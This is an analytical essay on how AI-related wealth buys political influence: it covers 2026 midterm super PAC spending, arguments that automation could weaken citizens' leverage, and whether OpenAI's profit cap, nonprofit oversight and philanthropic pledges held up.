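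Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million for the 2026 midterms, nearly $200 million more than he gave in 2024, according to a Bloomberg total cited in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). More than $200 million went toward the Senate race in Texas, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). Democrat James Talarico beat Republican Ken Paxton in that race, the first Democratic victory in a Texas Senate race since 1988. Democrats also won both houses of Congress.

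Talarico also had substantial funding in the Texas race. He raised $64 million in the third quarter, while Paxton raised only $18 million, and outside groups supporting Paxton accounted for less than half of the more than $500 million in advertising. Campaign money also buys more advertising per dollar than super PAC money, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election but can charge super PACs more. Talarico also made the donations a campaign issue, telling voters that Musk was "trying to buy Texas."

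Alex Keena, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, told Rogelberg that donations mainly influence which subjects a party talks about. By that standard, Musk may have kept much of his influence over Republicans, who will need donors again in 2028. Keena could be right, but his claim is difficult to test. Researchers can easily count defeated candidates, but they have no list of the bills that politicians never introduced because a donor would have disliked them.

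ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) calls Musk a trillionaire, so the $486 million he spent was less than 0.05% of his wealth. For a household with $200,000 in wealth, the same share would be about $100.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave at least that much, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Its opponent, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. Each network had one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

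AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, about a sixth of what Musk alone spent. Most of the PACs' money went into primaries, where research suggests spending is most effective.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
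| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won by 5.1 points |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
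| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won by 6.6 points |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and Leading the Future evidently wanted to make an example of him. He lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the industry did not get a friendlier member of Congress. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

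In South Carolina, Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the industry's money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline." *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) attributes the industry's support for Graham to its serious need for allies rather than to her being an outstanding champion of its cause. Seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers, and on the same day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

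The cryptocurrency industry spent even more than the AI industry. The writer Molly White, who tracks the two together, found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the side crypto and AI groups supported had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Roughly two-thirds of the industries' combined midterm spending was crypto money, so these results are weaker evidence about AI money than the headline suggests. It was also a bad year for Republicans, and some of these candidates would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

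Fairshake, the main crypto group, claimed to have won 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. White thinks such groups back sure winners to reward loyalty and to look powerful, since much of their influence in Congress comes from fear. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, and The Intercept calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Donors may well gain access to new members of Congress who didn't need their money to win.

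Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Supporters of regulation did better. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who favor AI and data center regulation, won all six of its races. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more said the same of issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

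### What the money changed in law

The AI industry's main goal in Washington was a federal law overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a measure from the budget bill. The super PAC Leading the Future launched the following month with about $100 million. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, and his administration had favored overriding them before the super PAC existed.

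A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return, it offered measures including twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Leading the Future was still seeking a national standard on election day, fifteen months after it launched.

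Ordinary lobbying seems to have gained companies more than they visibly got from the Bores race, at least in New York. Companies lobbied against the RAISE Act, and before signing it in December 2025, the governor negotiated a weaker version that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. She also wanted the law to match California's, so lobbying wasn't the only reason for the change.

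Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left. That money could still affect votes in the next Congress, because a legislator deciding how to vote on an AI bill has to consider which races the group might spend it on in 2028. If some legislators stay quiet as a result, the spending will have had an effect that election results don't show.

### Why AI might strengthen the link

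Campaign studies describe a world in which governments and rich people need millions of others to work, pay taxes and fight. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI could end that need. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their citizens because the money comes out of the ground. The argument goes like this:

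1. Companies replace workers with AI, starting with the most junior.
2. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages.
3. Educating people and keeping them healthy no longer pays for itself, so governments and companies have less reason to do it.
4. People who object can no longer strike effectively, and the state no longer needs them as soldiers or officials.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the idea from the economy to culture and government. All three have mostly served people's interests because they could not run without people. As AI takes over more of the work, changes in each could make the others serve people less well. For example, companies that no longer need workers could lobby for laws that suit them, and those laws could speed up automation. People could lose control this way without anyone staging a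 coup. Kulveit and colleagues think even the companies' owners might end up with little control, because an owner who kept making decisions personally would lose to competitors who left everything to AI.

History gives the argument some support. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries and concluded that governments taxed the rich most heavily when they were drafting mass armies. The top US income tax rate rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918. A state that fights with drones has less need to draft its citizens, and so less need to tax the rich heavily in return.

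The evidence on oil is less clear. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth made countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry and could spend its income without asking taxpayers. If they are right, public ownership of AI companies, which some people propose as a remedy for concentrated wealth, could make a government less dependent on its citizens.

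Trammell and Ho doubt that people whose labor has no value must lose everything. When one rich person cheats on taxes today, the other rich people in effect pay to have that person punished, since their own taxes support the courts. Each goes along because refusing would bring punishment too. This arrangement could continue after workers had lost their bargaining power. But Trammell and Ho admit that it depends on what the wealthy expect of each other, and that a shock could upset it. The same logic implies that rich people could sustain universal charity indefinitely, which nobody proposes relying on.

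Citizens would also still have votes, though nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone works. The argument from lost bargaining power is therefore plausible but untested. It also leaves the timing vague, and workers could use their bargaining power to secure shares or legal rights before they lose it.

### Amodei's warning and the experts' ratings

Dario Amodei, whose own company could produce some of these fortunes, made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. He warned of wealth so concentrated that it "will break society" (quoted in Fore). John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of US output at its peak. Musk had already passed that level, with nearly $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. Amodei expected "personal fortunes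 well into the trillions" (Fortune, 2026) and feared the political influence they would bring.

Amodei was also worried about the present. Data centers account for so much of US growth that the government has an interest in the success of a few companies. He thought this helped explain why technology companies were reluctant to criticize the government and why the government opposed regulating AI.

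His remedy, in a passage quoted on the blog *soup of numbers and operations*, is for the leaders of the AI boom to be "willing to give away both their wealth and their power." Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their wealth, but in the same year the company adopted a share structure that lets them keep 50.1% of the general vote after giving away nearly all their stock.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. They rated how serious 24 risks were, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and gave "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" 3.47, just behind the three highest risks, which all scored 3.49.

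The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by late 2030 at 18% if governments and companies took no new measures (confidence interval 12% to 25%), and at 11% if they took practical, affordable ones. For harm from a reckless race between developers, the same measures lowered the estimate further, from 17% to 7%. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies building AI are also the best placed to benefit from it.

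These percentages are less precise than they look. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of what experts believe, not as tested forecasts. The category combines political domination with ordinary inequality, and "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, the worldwide collapse of democracy or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A loss of $100 billion would be less than a tenth of Anthropic's market value. The ranking is more useful than the 18%, since the experts judged all the risks on the same scale.

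### From today's fortunes to much larger ones

At today's level of wealth, money reliably buys access and probably helps preserve laws that already suit the rich. It sometimes buys a powerful job. It is much worse at winning general elections, especially when voters know whose money it is.

Larger fortunes might not buy much more influence over elections. All spending on the 2024 federal elections came to about $16 billion. Musk could have paid for all of it with 1.6% of a trillion dollars, so his wealth does not limit his spending. He is already richer than a founder with a 2% stake in a $25 trillion company would be. Voters can watch only so many advertisements, and the Texas example suggests that a donor can become a liability.

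The incentive to lobby would grow with profits. A proposed tax that took 10% of a company's $1.26 trillion profit would cost it $126 billion a year. Reducing the chance of that tax by one percentage point would be worth $1.26 billion a year, more than a quarter of what all companies and groups together spend on federal lobbying. We don't know whether spending that much would reduce the chance by a point, because Kang's estimates come from an industry with far less at stake and with rivals lobbying on both sides.

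Those rivals may matter more than the size of any one fortune. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposing sides, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, spent $16.5 million helping Talarico against Musk's candidate. If one company earned most of the profits, its owners would face fewer opponents with comparable resources. They could also afford to buy media companies. In 2025 Larry Ellison, whose fortune comes from the cloud computing company Oracle, financed most of his son's $8 billion takeover of Paramount, which owns CBS News. That price would be a small fraction of the trillions that some people might soon have.

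## Whether earlier promises and oversight held

Company funds, founders' pledges and the Windfall Clause all depend on people keeping promises that may cost them far more later than when they made them. OpenAI is the closest test so far because it once promised its nonprofit nearly all of the largest profits it could make.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its backers pledged $1 billion. *Non-profit motives* reports that only about $130 million of that arrived. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk gave $38 million in the first years.

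By 2019 OpenAI needed more computing power than donors would pay for, so it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The company capped returns for investors and employees, and the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) expected to set lower caps for later investors and to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

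The nonprofit's own board was mainly responsible for enforcing the cap. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors. But the announcement also stated that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

OpenAI loosened the cap before removing it. It negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Sam Altman said in 2021 that the caps had fallen to single digits, but journalists reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not announce this change. At that rate, a cap of 100 times becomes about 620 times after ten years. Few investments grow by 20% a year for decades, so the cap would have become less and less likely to limit anyone's return.

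### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had the legal power to do this, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

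The directors controlled the company but not the employees who made it valuable, and those employees' support for Altman was enough to defeat the board, whatever their motive. Many of them were about to sell stock at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A group of nonprofits and labor leaders later told California's attorney general that employees had backed Altman to protect their shares. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI calls this claim outrageous and says there is no reason to doubt that their support was genuine.

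Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the firing. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the nonprofit would put safety ahead of profit, but much better evidence that directors with the legal right to remove a popular chief executive can still be unable to do it.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studied the case with Idan Reiter, thinks the directors made things worse by their own standards. Altman stayed, while the directors who cared most about safety and some leading safety researchers left. OpenAI, by contrast, says the nonprofit came out stronger, with five new independent directors within months, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

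### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review after reading news of the plan. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

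The two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October. It removed the cap and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the company in ordinary shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms the Foundation's power over the company's board and its safety committee's power to halt a model's release. It also sets these conditions:

- The Foundation must approve any sale of the company or change to its mission.
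- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The company must give the Foundation the research, models and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

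These conditions protect the Foundation's control much better than its money. None of them limits investors' returns or requires the Foundation to spend anything. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board. It could also give up the special shares that carry this power, because the memorandum leaves that decision to its directors.

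Most of those directors also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's one well-known attempt to overrule management lasted four days. The attorneys general are still a real check, though, and California told Aguilar and Bracy's coalition in 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask to change the agreement if the structure makes it hard to list its shares.

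### The cap and the 26% stake compared

The profit cap would have been worth far more to the nonprofit than 26% of the company if OpenAI became enormously profitable, but less if it was only moderately successful. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) gives the terms from documents written before most of OpenAI's later fundraising. Microsoft could recover its $13 billion and then earn $92 billion, and other investors and employees could earn about $150 billion. After these payments, about $255 billion in total, all profits would go to the nonprofit.

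Suppose OpenAI earns 1% of gross world product in a year ($1,263 billion), pays 21% of that in tax, and distributes the remaining $1 trillion or so.

1. Under the cap, investors and employees receive $255 billion and the nonprofit receives $745 billion. In each later year like this one, the nonprofit receives the full $1 trillion.
2. Under the present arrangement, the nonprofit receives 26%, or $260 billion, every year.

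The table compares the two for different totals paid out over OpenAI's lifetime.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | About $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $345 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| $1 trillion | $745 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The comparison leaves out possible changes to the Foundation's stake and to the caps. New share issues will shrink the Foundation's 26% stake. Its warrant could increase the stake, but PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) notes that the number of shares is undisclosed. For the nonprofit to receive as much as it would have under the cap at $1 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the stake to about 75%. The cap would also have become less generous to the nonprofit by the time such profits arrived. If every cap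 had risen by 20% a year until 2040, investors could have taken about $3.9 trillion out of $10 trillion. The nonprofit would have received the other $6.1 trillion, still more than twice as much as with its present stake.

How much the nonprofit lost therefore depends on how likely enormous profits are. Suppose OpenAI will pay out either $200 billion or $10 trillion in total. The cap on its 2023 terms is worth more to the nonprofit on average if the chance of the larger amount is above about 0.7%. Allowing for the long wait would raise that threshold, but probably only to a few percent.

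### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had turned it down because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new corporate structure. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control the technology.

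Altman gave employees another reason that month, saying the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI but not with many strong competitors. This is only partly convincing. If competition keeps profits modest, a cap of 100 times their investment costs investors nothing, so they would have little reason to insist on removing it. But the lower caps on later investors could have mattered much sooner.

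Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argued more convincingly in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, it would have received almost nothing until investors had taken most of their $255 billion. It can now sell shares to fund medical research much earlier.

Mowshowitz is the harshest critic, estimating in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and perhaps over $500 billion. He accepts that new investors might have refused a cap, but sees no reason to lift it for investors who had already agreed to one. Microsoft could bargain for a good deal because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure, but that doesn't explain why the nonprofit should have paid for it. Mowshowitz still thinks the conditions on control are about as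 good as anyone could have hoped for.

The nonprofit owned the right to profits above the cap, and OpenAI described this right as one of its charitable assets. Its directors voted unanimously to give it up.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024. He claimed that the company's founders had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken it and enriched themselves. He wanted a court order undoing the for-profit structure and $150 billion in damages, which would go to a charitable trust, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

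In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing OpenAI. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He was right that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI broke a promise, because the verdict form covered only the deadline (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026)). An appeal would still be difficult, because the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

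Deadlines like this favor an organization that changes a promise gradually, because a donor who waits to see where the early steps lead may run out of time to challenge them. OpenAI added a for-profit company in 2019, sold a large part of its future profits to Microsoft over the next four years, and removed the cap in 2025. Musk also owned a competing AI company, so he had his own reasons for wanting OpenAI to lose.

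### How much Giving Pledge signers have given

In 2010 Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates began asking other billionaires to promise publicly to give away at least half of their wealth, while alive or in their wills. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed this Giving Pledge. Its organizers describe it as a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that 32 of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed the pledge in 2010 were still billionaires, and that the combined wealth of those 32 had nearly quadrupled. Their fortunes grew by about 9% a year even after their gifts. Living signers can still keep the pledge through their wills, so those who have died are a fairer test. By the institute's count, only eight of the 22 who had died gave away at least half their wealth.

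Buffett made a more definite promise about his own giving, and kept it. In 2006 he set aside a fixed number of shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, for five foundations, and promised to hand over 5% of the remaining shares each year. He did so for at least nineteen years, and by mid-2025 his gifts totaled about $60 billion. A foundation expecting shares every summer would notice at once if they didn't come. The general pledge sets no deadline before the signer's death, and the Anthropic founders' pledge sets no deadline at all.

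### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

After Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the company's independent board chose its own new members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. This arrangement worked for about two decades, while the disagreements were small enough to stay private.

In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, although the boycott was probably not the only cause. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. The board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal and the two sides settled. In December 2025 Magnum, the ice cream company that Unilever spun off, introduced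 term limits that forced out the chair of the Ben & Jerry's board.

Unilever kept a narrower promise for much longer. The 2000 agreement required it to pay the Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation a yearly sum linked to sales, and no serious dispute over these payments arose until 2025. The payments were small, and everyone could calculate what Unilever owed. The social mission was much vaguer, and defending it eventually cost Unilever a great deal.

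Fried and Reiter conclude that overseers who can impose unlimited costs on owners will eventually provoke the owners into removing them. Fried therefore prefers Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough coalition can remove the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power. He expects trustees who know this to push the company "in a certain direction" without going too far. That might help the Trust survive, but trustees who avoid every decision that could get them removed would be little use in a conflict over money.

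### Novo Nordisk and other foundation-owned companies

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which traces its origins to the 1920s, has for decades controlled Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It owns about 28% of the company but casts about 77% of the votes, and its charter forbids it to sell the class of shares that carries most of its voting power. Danish law prevents founders from taking back such a foundation's assets. A public authority supervises the foundation, must approve changes to its charter and can remove directors who neglect their duties.

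In 2025, after the company's share price had fallen by more than half, the foundation demanded a largely new board, and the chair and six other directors left. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. So a nonprofit owner can replace a company's leaders and make the change last. But this dispute was about business performance, which other shareholders also cared about, and the staff did not threaten to leave. We can't infer from it whether the foundation would win a fight in which its mission cost investors money.

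Novo Nordisk's foundation is also a better example of lasting control than of fast giving, since its grants in 2024 were only about 1% of its assets. Steen Thomsen and colleagues have found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark tend to survive longer than others, though founders may be more likely to put a company under a foundation if it is already doing well.

In 2022, the family of Patagonia's founder gave 98% of the American clothing company's shares, all non-voting, to a nonprofit that funds environmental causes. The other 2%, which carry all the votes, went to a trust that the family guides. The family can no longer take the profits for itself, but four years is too short to know how the arrangement will fare under later trustees.

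American foundations can have forceful supervisors too. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company and supports a school for poor children tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court and stopped the sale because local people feared for their jobs. An elected enforcer will naturally pay most attention to voters at home. OpenAI's agreement with California commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state, which does nothing for people in other countries.

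### Why some promises lasted

Four things might make a promise last: an outside enforcer, fixed terms, publicity, and money that the person promising it has already handed over. All of these promises were public, so publicity alone cannot explain the different results. The table compares the other three.

| Promise | Outside enforcer | Fixed terms | Money already handed over | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
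| OpenAI's cap | Attorneys general | Partly; OpenAI could change them | Yes, but to a nonprofit whose directors also oversaw the company | Removed after six years |
| OpenAI nonprofit's control | Attorneys general | Yes, since 2025 | Not applicable | Failed in 2023; still in force on paper |
| Giving Pledge | None | No | No | Kept by eight of 22 signers who had died |
| Buffett's yearly gifts | None in practice | Yes | A part each year | Kept for at least nineteen years |
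| Ben & Jerry's board | Courts, if the board sued | No | No | Overridden after 22 years |
| Novo Nordisk's foundation | Danish authority | Yes | Yes | Still in control |

Among these cases, fixed terms have the best record. Buffett and Novo Nordisk's foundation had them, as did the one Unilever promise that lasted. Fixed terms make a missed payment obvious and leave less room to redefine what was owed.

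Giving profits to another organization helps only if that organization is independent. OpenAI's nonprofit had a right to the profits above the cap, but the directors who agreed to give up that right were also responsible for a company seeking investment. An enforcer would have had to protect the nonprofit from its own board. The attorneys general protected its voting rights, which were easy to describe in an agreement, but accepted that it would have a much smaller claim on the largest profits.

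Publicity seems to matter mostly because it alerts people who can act. Jennings opened her review because of news reports, whereas the rise in OpenAI's caps got little attention and nobody with power appears to have challenged it.

Six cases are too few to settle the question, especially since Novo Nordisk is well known partly because its foundation lasted. Only OpenAI's case involved the prospect of trillions of dollars. But by these standards, Anthropic's fund is closer to the Giving Pledge than to Novo Nordisk's foundation, because Anthropic owns it.
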